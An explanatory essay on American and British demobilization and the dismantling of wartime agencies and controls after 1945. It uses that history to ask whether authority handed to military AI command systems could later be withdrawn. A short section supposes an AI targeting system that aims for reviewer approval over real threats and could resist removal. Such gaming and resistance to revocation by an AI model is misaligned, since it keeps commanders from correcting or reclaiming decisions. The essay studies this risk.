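# Demobilization after 1945 and whether wartime authority given to AI command systems could be withdrawn

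## What grew during the war, and what would count as reversing it?

Demobilization is the release of people from the armed forces, and the return of units and equipment to peacetime levels, after a war. Between 1945 and 1947 the United States and Britain released most of the largest forces they had ever raised, and the United States also closed the civilian agencies that had run its war economy. Reconversion and decontrol accompanied demobilization. Reconversion is the return of factories, materials and workers from war to civilian production. Decontrol is the removal of wartime rules on prices, wages, rationing and the use of materials.

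Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence to find targets and plan operations, and a major war would press them to hand over more of that work. The 1940s are a natural place to look for evidence of whether they could take that authority back after the war, because governments in that decade gave out enormous powers in an emergency and later recovered many of them. How useful the comparison is depends on exactly what grew during the war and what counts as recovering it.

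### The wartime expansion

The growth in military personnel is the easiest to measure. The National WWII Museum counts 334,473 members of the US armed forces in 1939 and 12,209,238 in 1945, about thirty-six times as many. The 1945 total includes the Coast Guard and the 1939 total does not, but the Coast Guard is too small to change the ratio. Much of the growth came after 1941, when the total was 1.8 million. It passed 9 million in 1943.

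Britain started with larger forces for its size. Peter Howlett, in *Fighting with Figures*, a compendium of official war statistics, gives 480,000 people in the forces in June 1939 and 5.09 million in June 1945, almost a quarter of the working population. A minister later told Parliament that the total on 18 June 1945 was 5,136,700. In both countries, most of those who served were conscripts.

Public spending rose as the armed forces grew, and lawmakers loosened the rules that normally slow it down. American agencies involved in the war effort could sign contracts without following ordinary contracting law, and the Navy could buy ships and aircraft without competitive bids. The Federal Reserve Banks could buy up to $5 billion of government debt directly from the Treasury. Money is a poor measure of what the British state commanded, because, as Howlett describes, Winston Churchill's government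 switched in May 1940 from planning in pounds to planning in physical resources such as labor and steel. Munitions and related industries grew from 16 percent of civil employment in 1939 to 23 percent in 1943. Even that understates the shift, because 43 percent of textile workers were making supplies for the forces by the end of 1943.

Legal powers grew fastest. The *First War Powers Act, 1941*, passed eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, let the president move functions between executive agencies by order, regardless of earlier law. Only the General Accounting Office, Congress's own auditor, was exempt. The Act also allowed censorship of mail and cables to and from foreign countries. The Second War Powers Act (U.S. Congress, 1942) let the president allocate any material or facility on whatever terms he considered necessary, wherever defense needs would cause a shortage. Anyone who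 willfully broke the resulting rules risked a year in prison.

British powers affected individuals more directly. Men aged 18 to 50 were liable for military service, women were liable for the auxiliary services or civil defense, and the Essential Work Orders controlled workers' movement between jobs. According to Howlett's tables, courts in England and Wales convicted 332,445 people under the Defence Regulations in 1940, nine in ten of them for lighting offenses during the blackout. The tables also show convictions for breaking the controls on industry rising from 20 in 1939 to 24,237 in 1944.

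Washington needed new agencies to use its new powers. HyperWar's *The War Agencies of the Executive Branch of the Federal Government*, an official list as of the end of 1945, has well over a hundred entries, though it counts some agencies two or three times because they merged or changed names. Most of the important ones began with an executive order, which the president signs without a vote in Congress. Many were in the Office for Emergency Management, a framework within the president's own office. ibiblio's *Emergency War Agencies*, a wartime government directory, lists thirteen war agencies there.

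| Agency | What it did | Legal origin |
|---|---|---|
| War Production Board (WPB) | Allocated materials and directed industry to war production | Executive order, January 1942 |
| Office of Price Administration (OPA) | Set price ceilings and rationed consumer goods | Executive order, April 1941; statute, January 1942 |
| National War Labor Board | Settled labor disputes and, from October 1942, ruled on wage changes | Executive order, January 1942 |
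| War Manpower Commission | Oversaw the supply and training of workers | Executive order, April 1942 |
| Foreign Economic Administration | Ran Lend-Lease aid to allies and buying abroad | Executive order, September 1943 |
| Office of Strategic Services | Gathered intelligence and ran secret operations | Military order, June 1942 |

The OPA stands out because it had its own statute. That statute was also temporary. A 1946 joint resolution, *Extending the effective period of the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942*, moved its expiry date from 30 June 1946 to 30 June 1947.

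New methods are harder to count, and they are the part of the expansion that most resembles what an army does when it adopts AI. The British War Cabinet came to run the economy largely through a Manpower Budget, which divided the available workers among departments. Ministers fought over it because the division of workers in effect decided strategy. In December 1941 the American service chiefs began to meet as the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on the president's instructions and without a statute. In both cases more or less the same people held office as before, but they made decisions differently.

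### Three grades of reversal

"Reversal" can mean at least three things here, and a government can achieve one of them without the others.

The weakest form of reversal is a reduction in size, with fewer people, less money and fewer offices. A stronger form is ending a power, so that nobody can lawfully give the kind of order it allowed. The strongest is a return to the prewar way of deciding, in which the people who used to make a decision make it again, by something like the old procedure.

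The WPB shows that an agency can close while its powers continue. On 4 October 1945 President Harry Truman signed an executive order that terminated the Board, set up a Civilian Production Administration and transferred the Board's functions to it. A count of closed agencies would include the Board, even though none of its powers had ended. A manufacturer still subject to a materials order had the same obligations as the week before, but now dealt with a different agency.

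A power can also fall out of use while the law behind it remains. In February 1947, Truman sent Congress recommendations on more than 100 laws still tied to the emergencies that Franklin Roosevelt had declared in 1939 and 1941 (Truman Library, 1947). Truman asked Congress to repeal 24 of them. Another 36 were permanent laws that come into force only in an emergency. Truman told agencies to stop using these under the old emergencies by 15 March, but left the laws in place for the next emergency. Whether those powers were withdrawn depends on whether withdrawal requires repeal.

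Congress planned from the beginning for these powers to end, mainly by writing expiry dates (also called sunset clauses) into the laws, so that a power would end on a set date unless the legislature renewed it. The president's authority to reorganize agencies would lapse no later than six months after the war, and agencies would then resume their functions "as heretofore or as hereafter by law may be provided". Most of the Second War Powers Act was to expire on 31 December 1944, after which the laws it had amended would apply as though it had never passed. On paper, this automatic expiry came close to the strongest grade of reversal.

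An expiry date binds only until someone changes it. The legal notes on Chan Robles, an online law library, list nine later acts between 1944 and 1949 that altered the expiry section of the Second War Powers Act. Some powers also had no expiry date. The 1941 Act's time limit did not cover the president's power to freeze foreign-owned property, which applied in any declared national emergency.

The armed forces show the widest gap between how far wartime growth was reversed and how far wartime methods were. By 30 June 1947 they had shrunk to about 1.57 million people, roughly an eighth of their peak, but the prewar way of running them did not come back. That year the National Security Act gave the Joint Chiefs a permanent legal footing and placed the services under a single Secretary of Defense. *Peace Becomes Cold War, 1945-1950*, from the U.S. Army Office of the Chief of Military History,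 describes wartime unified control as a set of "temporary arrangements" that officials then wanted to make lasting.

Congress debated a wartime method at length and voted to keep a version of it. This should not count as a failure to demobilize, as it would if the method had stayed because nobody was able to remove it. Some scholars expect any crisis to leave some growth behind. They call this the ratchet effect, the claim that government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not back to where it would otherwise have been. For AI, the question is whether the people who gave authority away could have taken it back if they had wanted to, regardless of what they then chose to do.

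### AI command systems

An AI command system is software that uses AI to build the military picture, propose or rank targets, or issue orders, with people approving some, all or none of its outputs. Such systems are already used in wars. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, describes how the American effort developed from Project Maven, which the Department of Defense began in 2017 to recognize targets in surveillance data, into the Maven Smart System, which became a flagship of NATO's intelligence and surveillance program after the software company Palantir took the project over. It also covers Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used for targeting. Delegating authority to such a system means letting its output settle something a commander would otherwise have decided. The commander keeps, in principle, the right to take the decision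 back, and doing so is called revocation. People in the field describe the degree of delegation by the human's position, which can be inside the loop (nothing happens without approval), on the loop (the system acts and a person can stop it) or outside it. These labels can mislead because they describe only the formal position. An officer who approves hundreds of proposed targets a day, with no independent picture to check them against, is inside the loop even though the software's output settles most of the decisions.

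A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A targeting system that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier has a different problem: it is wrong about the world, and better data may fix it. Suppose instead that training has produced a system that aims at proposals its reviewers will accept, when its makers wanted it to find real threats. That system could see the battlefield accurately and still steer a campaign badly, and better data would only help it win approval. Misalignment implies neither malice nor consciousness. It matters for revocation because staying in charge makes many different aims easier to pursue, so a misaligned system could have a reason to resist removal that ordinary faulty equipment lacks.

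### The argument from 1945

Someone who is relaxed about handing command roles to AI in wartime could reason from the 1940s like this:

1. The wartime expansion of the American and British states was very large.
2. The two governments largely reversed it within about two years.
3. The conditions that allowed this would also hold after a war in which AI systems had command roles.
4. So governments could withdraw the authority they had given to those systems.

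This is a reconstruction, not a report of any published author's position, and it is set out in steps so that a reader can dispute them one at a time.

The first step is the safest, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. A thirty-six-fold expansion followed by a rapid contraction shows that size alone does not prevent reversal. It does not show that small things are easy to reverse. An AI command system might be small by every measure in this section, with a few contracts, some data centers and a modest staff, and still be important because many decisions ran through it.

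Whether the second step is true depends on the grade of reversal. It holds well for the number of people in uniform, less well for legal powers, and less well again for ways of deciding. Britain also kept many of its economic controls for longer than the United States did. The conclusion, however, is about authority. An army could retire half of its AI systems and let the other half decide as before, or it could cancel their formal authority and keep them running as "advisers" whose advice nobody has time to question. Neither would revoke their authority in the sense that matters, which requires people to be making the decisions again. The homecoming of some ten million soldiers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and what became of powers such as the allocation of steel is a more useful precedent.

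The argument depends most on its third step, which claims both that historians can identify the conditions that made reversal possible in 1945 and that those conditions would be present again. Either claim could be wrong. If so, there may still be other ways to withdraw authority given to AI, but 1945 would no longer be a reason for confidence that it can be recovered.

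## How did the American and British forces shrink so fast?

The American and British governments each set a rule for who should go home first, then released people as fast as the supply of ships and clerks and the needs of the occupation of Germany and Japan allowed. American releases soon went much faster than the generals wanted, and their one serious attempt to slow the releases failed.

### The American point system

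After the First World War the US Army had discharged its men by unit, and many officers wanted to do so again. Release by unit is easy to run and keeps the remaining units at full strength. *Redeployment and Demobilization*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, describes an air staff memorandum of June 1943 that made both points. By 1945, however, the older divisions held many men who had come overseas as replacements in the last months of the fighting, as the National WWII Museum's *The Points Were All That Mattered* explains. If the Army had sent such a division home whole, the newcomers would have left before veterans in younger divisions. The War Department's planners also doubted that soldiers and their families would accept it.

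So the planners decided to release soldiers individually. Some people wanted to release men as jobs opened up for them, but Congress banned that. The planners turned to soldiers' opinions about what should count toward release. In a May 1945 report reprinted in Newsday's *From the archives*, Fred Vinson, who ran the government's war mobilization office, said the standards rested on "the views of the enlisted personnel themselves".

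The Army published the formula on 10 May 1945, two days after Germany surrendered. Sharp (1976), in *Bring the Boys Home*, a dissertation on the American demobilization, gives it in full. An enlisted soldier received:

- one point for each month in the Army since 16 September 1940
- one further point for each of those months spent overseas
- five points for each combat decoration, including the Purple Heart for wounds, and for each campaign star
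- twelve points for each child under 18, up to three children

These weights ranked soldiers for release. The War Department then set a "critical score", at first 85, and discharged everyone who had at least that many points. Planners wanted a score that would cut the Army to the size they thought they needed to defeat Japan. When the Army needed fewer people, the Department lowered the score and did not have to reopen the argument about who deserved to go first.

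A hypothetical infantryman drafted in April 1943 would have served for 29 months (29 points) by 2 September 1945, the day Japan formally surrendered. With 16 of those months overseas (16 points), three campaign stars (15 points) and one child (12 points), he would have 72 points. Another man with the same record but no children would have 60. A third man who joined a year later, with 17 months of service, 12 months overseas and two stars, would have 39. The table compares these scores with the successive thresholds. All three men would have had fewer points in May.

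| Date | Critical score | Father (72) | Childless friend (60) | Later draftee (39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1945 | 85 | stays | stays | stays |
| 3 September 1945 | 80 | stays | stays | stays |
| 1 October 1945 | 70 | may leave | stays | stays |
| November 1945 | 60 | | may leave | stays |
| 19 December 1945 | 50 | | | stays |

The father is released a month earlier because of his child. With three children he would have scored 96 in September and 88 in May, enough to leave under the first threshold. Three children earned more points than seven medals. The later draftee has to wait for a different rule. From November the Army Air Forces were releasing men with 50 to 59 points if they had two years' service, and by the time the Army dropped points in June 1946, two years in uniform was enough by itself.

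Reaching the critical score did not guarantee a man passage home, because commanders could keep people whose skills they called essential. Some stretched the term to cover drivers and clerks. The War Department kept cutting the list of essential jobs for enlisted men, and by late August 1945 only three remained: makers of orthopedic braces, radio transmitter attendants and technicians who measured brain waves.

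Most servicemen seem to have thought the system fair in principle, but a great many complained about it. Childless men who had spent two years overseas objected that they had had little chance to become fathers. Combat soldiers resented that clerks far behind the lines earned the same monthly overseas credit. One Nebraska farmer with two sons in the service wanted the system's designers "drawn and quartered". Sharp concludes that including so many factors in the formula gave people more reasons to feel wronged.

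The Navy published its own discharge formula, which gave credit for age, length of service and dependents but none for time at sea. More than 85 percent of the people who wrote to the Navy Department complained about that omission, and within a month the Navy gave in. From 15 September it allowed half a point for each year of age, half a point for each month on active duty, a quarter of a point for each month outside the United States, and ten points for dependents. The Marines, who had done little planning, copied the Army's scheme unchanged.

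### Bevin's age-and-service scheme

Britain used a much simpler rule. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour in Churchill's wartime coalition, based the order of release on age and length of service alone. In the usual account, two months in uniform counted as one year of age. The total placed each man in a numbered release group, and the services released the groups in order. A smaller scheme released some men early for urgent reconstruction work such as building.

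Every two months of service count as one year of age. In June 1945, a man of 24 who joined up in September 1939 has served 69 months, which add 34.5 to his age for a total of 58.5. A man of 40 whom the Army called up in June 1942 has served 36 months, which add 18 for a total of 58. The two leave at nearly the same time, the younger man slightly earlier. A man of 24 who joined in June 1942 has a total of only 42 and waits far longer.

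Under the British scheme, each extra year of service in effect counted as much as six years of age. Medals, battles, children and time overseas did not count. This was harsh on young men who had fought a short but terrible war, but it left little to argue about, because a clerk could work out anyone's place in the order of release from his dates of birth and enlistment. In the summer of 1945 an American could still hope that his unit would get credit for one more campaign, but a British serviceman could not move up that way.

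George Isaacs, Bevin's successor, later gave Parliament the totals from 18 June 1945, when releases began, to 31 March 1949. Hansard (1949), the official record of parliamentary debates, lists them by service.

| Service | Total released | Of whom men | Of whom women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 3,436,960 | 3,207,310 | 229,650 |
| Royal Air Force | 1,240,600 | 1,073,400 | 167,200 |
| Royal Navy | 866,400 | 784,890 | 81,510 |
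| All three | 5,543,960 | 5,065,600 | 478,360 |

The total counts departures over almost four years. It is larger than the 5,136,700 people who were in uniform at the start, so it must include people who joined after June 1945 and then left. It therefore cannot be used to measure how much of the wartime force went home.

Most of the departures came in the first eighteen months. In the year to 31 October 1946, 2,716,180 men left under the age-and-service rule, more than half of all the men in the table. According to an answer to Parliament in Hansard (1946), these departures amounted to 59.5 percent of June 1945 strength for the Navy and the RAF, and 57.1 percent for the Army.

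### How fast the Americans went

The United States had about 12 million people in uniform when Japan surrendered in August 1945, about 2.7 million in July 1946 and about 1.6 million in June 1947. Some popular accounts give 1.5 million for mid-1946, which is a year too early. According to the U.S. Army Office of the Chief of Military History, the Army released half of its eight million people by the end of 1945 and rather more than half of the rest in the next six months. That left somewhat under two million soldiers and airmen in mid-1946, not counting sailors, so the total could not have been as low as 1.5 million.

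The services told Congress in August 1945 what they intended, and the table compares those intentions with where they stood on 30 June 1947.

| Service | Strength stated in August 1945 | Planned strength | Strength on 30 June 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, including air forces | 8,050,000 | 2,500,000 by July 1946 | 990,000 |
| Navy | over 3,300,000 | 550,000 by September 1946 | 484,000 |
| Marine Corps | 421,370 enlisted men | 100,000 enlisted men, plus officers | 92,000 |

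Accounts that put the Army at 684,000 in 1947 leave out 306,000 people in the air forces, which were still part of it.

The Navy and the Marines shrank to roughly the level they had planned, but the Army's plans kept changing. In the spring of 1945, with Japan still fighting, the War Department planned to cut the Army from 8.3 million to 7 million by the end of the year, Time reported. On 28 August it told Congress that the Army would have 2.5 million people on 1 July 1946. A month later Truman put the Army's maximum size at 1.95 million and proposed cutting its budget by $28.7 billion, about half. Two days later the War Department announced a figure of 1.63 million for July 1946, more than a third below what it had told Congress about a month earlier.

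Discharges also ran ahead of schedule. In August the Army expected them to peak at 156,800 a week the following January. In October it was already discharging more than 40,000 people a day, nearly twice that rate. The Army Air Forces shrank from 2.25 million people at the end of August to 889,000 at the end of December and 456,000 at the end of the following June.

### Clerks, ships and occupation duty

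Everyone leaving the Army had to pass through a separation center, where clerks checked their records, doctors examined them, and other staff took pension claims, explained veterans' benefits and handed over their final pay. At the start of September 1945, the Army's roughly 22 centers could handle about 300,000 people a month, and about 500,000 eligible people were already waiting. Lowering the critical score in October made another 84,500 enlisted airmen and women eligible.

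Paperwork caused some of the delay. Clerks at Fort Dix in New Jersey held men back while they looked for missing records, but those at Fort Devens in Massachusetts let soldiers supply the missing facts and swear to them. Devens initially planned to discharge 350 men a day, and on 20 September it discharged 788. The centers were also losing clerks, who earned points toward discharge like other soldiers. The Army had to fly more than 1,200 finance clerks back from Europe and train about a thousand new ones a month. It could do little about a government-wide economy drive that was cutting 50,000 of the War Department's civilian workers at the same time.

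The Army Air Forces relieved much of the pressure by opening 32 separation bases of their own in September. They cleared their backlog by 1 November and closed the last of the bases in February.

Shipping was the next obstacle, especially in the Pacific, where a voyage home took about twice as long as one from Europe. In September the Army brought home about 383,000 people from Europe and the Mediterranean and only 79,000 from the Pacific. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, had authorized combat ships to carry troops from 6 September, an effort code-named Magic Carpet. On one trip the aircraft carrier *Saratoga* brought back more than 3,500 soldiers.

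Members of Congress asked why hundreds of cargo ships were not also bringing troops home. The Navy answered that fitting out one Victory-class freighter for passengers cost $430,000 and took 72 days, by which time the shortage would be over. The forecast proved right. By mid-December the Navy expected to have 862,000 berths in the Pacific over the next three months for 799,200 eligible sailors and marines. Once there were enough ships, the only remaining reason to keep people overseas was that the Army needed them there.

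Of the reasons for keeping men in the Army, occupation duty was the one soldiers and their families found hardest to accept. Estimates of how many men it required also kept changing. In August an Army general told Congress that the Pacific would need 900,000 men. On 18 September Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation of Japan, announced that 200,000 would be enough for that country, though he had earlier asked for 500,000. The announcement surprised the Army, the State Department and the White House. Truman kept calm in public but told his budget director that the move was political. After the announcement, it was much harder to argue that the Army needed every man it was holding.

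### Pressure at home and in the ranks

Sharp attributes the speed of demobilization to public opinion and describes how it reached the people who set the numbers. Congressmen received thousands of letters, some with photographs of babies, and delegations from the Servicemen's Fathers Release Association and the Bring Home Daddy Clubs. Miners, policemen, doctors, teachers and college football coaches also asked for particular men back. Robert Patterson, who became Secretary of War in September, estimated in the summer that the Army would lose more than a million men if it granted every such request.

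Patterson refused most requests for exceptions, because each one he granted made the next harder to refuse. His concern proved justified in October, when the Army discharged Charles Trippi, a low-point soldier who had spent most of his service playing football, after Georgia's two senators took an interest. A Tampa reporter revealed the discharge, and one Ohio congressman said he had received hundreds of letters about the Department's failure to follow its own rules.

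Soldiers and sailors stuck idle in camps wrote the most bitter letters. Many believed officers were keeping the Army large to protect their own ranks, and some congressmen repeated the charge on the floor. One congressman introduced a resolution to return every general to his prewar rank. Some legislators saw rapid demobilization as a way to put civilians firmly back in charge of the military, and others were glad to cut the budget. Truman worried privately about the pace but said little in public.

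The Army was therefore in a weak position when it tried to slow demobilization. On 4 January 1946 the War Department announced that it would release 1.55 million eligible men over six months, not the three it had promised. Truman supported the change. The reason was sound enough, since men were leaving the occupation forces faster than new draftees could replace them, but the delay broke a promise to people who had been counting the days.

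In Manila, 4,000 soldiers had already demonstrated on Christmas Day over a canceled sailing. On 6 January about 20,000 marched on the Army's headquarters there, where sympathizers inside printed letters to the president and Congress on the Army's mimeograph machines. Within days, soldiers were demonstrating in Guam, Japan, India, Paris, London, Frankfurt, Hawaii and California.

Some of the protests came close to mutiny, which would have been unthinkable six months earlier, but most commanders tolerated them. Dwight Eisenhower, who had become the Army's chief of staff in November, ordered an inquiry into the Manila march. The investigators attributed the trouble mainly to homesickness and advised against mass punishment. Eisenhower then banned further demonstrations and threatened courts-martial, but he also eased the conditions for release again.

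The slowdown did not last. Between January and June 1946 the Army's strength fell by more than two million, well over the 1.55 million announced in January, even though new draftees were still coming in. The U.S. Army Office of the Chief of Military History notes that the public outcry died down only after these cuts. The demonstrations and the letters pressed for the same thing at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, but it is fairly clear that the Army tried to keep its people and could not.

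British airmen went further and stopped work. In January 1946 men at RAF stations around Karachi refused duty, and the strikes spread across India and Ceylon and as far as Singapore. Perhaps 50,000 men at some sixty stations took part. They wanted faster release and better conditions, and many resented the use of British ships to carry Americans home. The strikes were peaceful, and each lasted from a few days to about a week and a half. They were legally mutinies, and courts-martial sent a few of the men to prison.

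The airmen had some reason to think they were being released last. In February 1946, Jack Lawson, the Secretary of State for War, told Parliament that by the end of June the Army would have released 69 percent of its strength on VE Day (the day of victory in Europe), the Navy 66 percent and the RAF 64 percent (Hansard, 1946). The overall difference was small, but it looked larger to airmen in Karachi because the same release group could come out months later in one service than in another.

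Most members of the American and British wartime armies were conscripts who wanted to leave, and a large part of each electorate wanted them home. Neither government had to force its army to give anything up, and both had more trouble keeping people than releasing them. A government would face the opposite difficulty with an AI command system that nobody was impatient to switch off.

### Truman's remainder method

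After the first rush of demobilization, the size of the American forces depended on Truman's effort to balance the budget. According to the U.S. Army Office of the Chief of Military History, he developed a "remainder method" for military spending and used it through fiscal year 1950. He subtracted all other spending from expected revenue and recommended what was left for the armed forces.

With invented figures, if the Treasury expected $40 billion in revenue and the rest of the government would cost $28 billion, the forces could have $12 billion. If interest on the war debt or the cost of veterans' benefits rose by $2 billion, the forces could have only $10 billion, even if nothing about Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had changed. Planners normally decide what the forces have to do, work out how many people that takes and then find the cost. Truman started from the money available, and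 the services had to work out what they could do with it.

The resulting ceiling limited the Army to just over a million troops for fiscal year 1947. To meet it, the Army stopped calling up draftees, released everyone drafted since the war, and discharged all others who were eligible. By 30 June 1947 it consisted entirely of volunteers, although Congress brought conscription back the following year.

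Letters and demonstrations explain the speed of demobilization in late 1945 and early 1946, but they had died down by the summer of 1946, and the Army still shrank to about half its mid-1946 size within a year. The remainder method explains these later cuts, because a budget rule can keep cutting a force after the public has lost interest.

### What the speed cost

The point system was meant to be fair to individuals, but it did a lot of damage to units. Because it released the most experienced people first, a squadron or battalion lost its best mechanics and sergeants, then filled up with men from elsewhere who had the right job title on paper and wanted to go home themselves. *Redeployment and Demobilization* describes both the departures and the replacements as harming each unit. The Army Air Forces had 218 groups when Japan surrendered, 109 at Christmas and 54 by the end of June 1946,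 and the remaining groups were much weaker than one would expect from their number. In October 1945 Major General St. Clair Streett, who commanded the air forces based in the United States, warned that they would soon be no more than "a symbolic instrument of National Defense".

Equipment remained after the people who knew how to use it had left. On 1 May 1946 the Army Air Forces had about 24,000 aircraft in the continental United States, of which about 8,200 were in use and 15,000 in storage. Vehicles and weapons across the Army deteriorated because there were too few trained maintenance troops. The officers who argued in 1943 for releasing whole units had foreseen this problem.

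How much the rapid shrinkage mattered depends on what the forces might have had to do. Truman, Marshall, Eisenhower and others warned of the danger at the time. Sharp, writing thirty years later, thinks they overestimated it. He sees the Soviet Union as the only conceivable threat, and thinks it was too busy with its own troubles, many of them caused by its own rapid demobilization, to be as dangerous as people feared. The United States also had the atomic bomb. Sharp judged with hindsight, and mainly considered the danger of attack, but a country that is safe from attack can still be unable to do something it wants to do abroad.

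China is the best example of that narrower cost. Civil war was breaking out there between Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government and the Communists as American strength in the Pacific was shrinking. Buchanan and Lawlor (2026) connect the two in *Demobilization, Disintegration, and Mutiny*, arguing that rapid demobilization, which Truman called a "disintegration", and soldiers' protests around the world constrained American policymakers between September 1945 and February 1946. This left Washington with very limited military options while it was trying to establish its position in Asia.

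Troop numbers were only part of the constraint. The United States did send marines to North China, and *Marines and Mothers*, a study of resistance to that deployment, recounts how they sent home blunt accounts of conditions there while mothers campaigned against American involvement. Many Americans could see the risk of getting stuck in someone else's civil war. The government doubted that Chiang could win unless Americans fought alongside his troops, and it considered sending them to fight unacceptable. Even with a larger army, then, the United States might have stayed out of the war. Buchanan and Lawlor's argument supports the more limited claim that by early 1946 American leaders had lost much of their freedom to choose because of a demobilization they had tried and failed to slow.

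## How were the American wartime agencies closed?

Most soldiers were eager to leave the armed forces, but the officials who ran the American war economy disagreed about whether to give up their powers. The heads of the War Production Board (WPB) wanted to lift its orders as soon as the fighting ended. The heads of the Office of Price Administration (OPA), backed by the president, fought unsuccessfully for more than a year to keep their price ceilings. The OPA matters more for the argument from 1945 because its officials sincerely believed that giving up their authority would be a disaster.

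The closures followed plans that officials had begun a year earlier. In September 1944 Franklin Roosevelt asked the Bureau of the Budget to work out how to "liquidate war agencies and reconvert the Government to peace". After Japan surrendered, Harry Truman had three senior officials turn the bureau's work into recommendations. ibiblio's *Postlude to War*, part of the bureau's official history, lists eighteen major agencies that had ended by the close of 1945.

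Some of these closures were complete. On 16 August 1945, the day after the announcement of Japan's surrender, the War Manpower Commission dropped all its controls over workers, and it closed five weeks later. Other closures mainly moved work between offices, as when the State and Commerce Departments took over parts of the Foreign Economic Administration. As agencies closed, Truman put reconversion under the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion. According to ibiblio, this left the guidance of reconversion more centralized than the war program had ever been.

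### The War Production Board and its successors

Donald Nelson, the WPB's chairman, had favored a quick removal of controls since the autumn of 1943. In June 1944 he announced a plan to let manufacturers make civilian goods wherever the war left materials and workers idle. The armed services objected and demanded his removal. Nelson left on a mission to China at the president's request, and his replacement, Julius Krug, kept the plan. Work under it had nearly stopped by December, when the war in Europe slowed and munitions schedules rose again, but officials kept planning out of public view.

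After Germany surrendered, the OPA wanted Krug to lift his production controls more slowly, because its price ceilings depended on them. Suppose cloth is short, and a manufacturer earns more on an expensive dress than on a cheap shirt. If nobody allocates the cloth, most of it goes into dresses, and a low price ceiling on shirts is useless because the shops have none. Krug accepted that some controls should stay, but he thought a board created for war production should not run them in peacetime.

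Truman partly sided with the OPA. In a letter of 9 August 1945, held by the Truman Library, he asked Krug to keep limiting inventories and allocating scarce materials for low-priced goods, powers that Krug wanted his agency to give up. He also asked the staff to "be good soldiers and remain in service until the need has passed".

The War Production Board revoked most of its orders within weeks. According to an August report in Utah Digital Newspapers (1945), it dropped all but 40 of its 400 controls. By the end of the month the Board had ended the Controlled Materials Plan, which had divided the main metals among war programs, and freed every metal except tin, lead and antimony. This was the real withdrawal of authority, even though the Board was still open, because a factory owner could now buy copper and decide what to make with it.

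The order that closed the War Production Board on 3 November changed much less, because it passed the Board's functions to the Civilian Production Administration (CPA). Under its text, the Truman Library's *Creating the Civilian Production Administration and Terminating the War Production Board*, only the chairman and members lost their posts, and existing regulations stayed in force. According to ibiblio, the CPA took over some 60 orders, more than the 40 controls reported in the August newspaper, perhaps because the two counts used different units.

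Some wartime controls remained two months after the Civilian Production Administration (CPA) replaced the War Production Board. The CPA's *Products & Priorities, Supplement No. 5* (1946), which has "Formerly War Production Board" printed under the agency's name, lists orders in force on 1 January 1946 for tin, lead, molasses, kapok, uranium and the cloth in men's trousers. The basic priorities regulation still required firms to report wrongly rejected orders to the old board.

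The CPA also used wartime powers to direct materials to peacetime housing. A housing regulation gave builders of moderately priced homes priority for bathtubs, radiators, soil pipe and bricks, and gave veterans priority for the homes. Sawmills had to set aside part of their output. These measures relied on the priorities system the WPB had built for munitions. The order creating the CPA required its head to work toward closing it, and he could end any function he thought the country no longer needed.

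| Date | Formal step | What ended | What continued elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | The WPB revokes most of its orders | Most controls on materials and production | Controls on scarce items such as tin and textiles |
| 3 November 1945 | The CPA replaces the WPB | The posts of chairman and members | All powers, other staff and some 60 orders |
| 12 December 1946 | Truman merges the CPA, the OPA and two other offices into an Office of Temporary Controls | Four separate agencies | Most of their remaining powers |
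| May and June 1947 | Truman closes the Office of Temporary Controls | The office, and its authority to place compulsory orders with manufacturers | Rent control, rice prices and allocation powers, in three different places |

Truman made the December merger by *Executive Order 9809*, which again kept existing regulations in force. The U.S. Supreme Court (1947) upheld the merger the following April. It held that the president could still use his wartime authority to combine agencies because the country was technically still at war, although the fighting had stopped.

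By then Congress had lost patience with successor agencies. In March 1947 it declared that it intended the Office of Temporary Controls to close by 30 June. Truman complied in *Executive Order 9841* (1947), which mostly transferred powers to other officials. The Housing Expediter received rent control, the Secretary of Agriculture the control of rice prices, and the Secretary of Commerce the power to allocate materials. The order expressly withdrew one power, which was the authority under a 1916 law to make manufacturers accept government orders.

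American production control ended in August 1945 for most of industry judging by the orders, in November 1945 judging by agency names, and in mid-1947 or later judging by the laws. Bernstein (1965), in *The Removal of War Production Board Controls on Business, 1944–1946*, found that businessmen were undecided and divided over whether controls should end as quickly as possible, and that agencies argued with one another. A company short of steel, for example, might well have preferred to keep an official who could get it some.

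### The National War Labor Board

The National War Labor Board had succeeded largely because the unions promised not to strike during the war, and that promise expired when Japan surrendered. Truman asked the unions to keep accepting the Board's decisions until a conference could design a replacement, but they refused. After years of restraint they expected to do better by bargaining, and employers also wanted the government out of the negotiations.

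The Board's members had shared that wish and had prepared only to finish their backlog. When strikes spread in the autumn, the members told Truman that the Board was too weak to deal with them, and it closed on 31 December 1945. A National Wage Stabilization Board took over part of the work, deciding how large a wage increase an employer could use to justify a higher price.

### The fight over the price law

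Executive orders alone could not keep the Office of Price Administration (OPA) running, because its power over prices came from a temporary statute, the Emergency Price Control Act. Congress had renewed the Act in 1944 and 1945, and it was due to expire on 30 June 1946.

The Office of Price Administration gave up the easier controls quickly. It ended the rationing of gasoline, fuel oil, stoves and processed foods on 16 August 1945, and by the end of the year it rationed only sugar. It also freed several hundred products from price ceilings in the first hundred days. Its harder task, set by Truman, was to keep the cost of living from rising while other agencies removed the production and wage controls that had helped to hold it down.

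Members of the administration disagreed about whether that was wise. *Price Controls, Politics, and the Perils of Policy by Analogy* (Flamm 1996) describes new, inexperienced officials who did not agree on whether inflation or unemployment was the main threat, or on whether price controls would help. Chester Bowles, the head of the OPA, feared inflation. John Snyder, who ran the reconversion office, told Truman in August that 8 million people might be out of work by spring, a forecast that proved far too high.

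By the spring of 1946 price ceilings were already weakening. In February, after a wave of strikes, Truman had agreed to let industries raise prices to cover many wage increases. The Office of Price Administration's *Eighteenth Quarterly Report* (1946) shows that consumer prices rose 4.1 percent in the 34 months to March 1946 and then 2.4 percent in the next three months, while the old price control law was still in force. The monthly rate in those three months was about seven times the earlier one.

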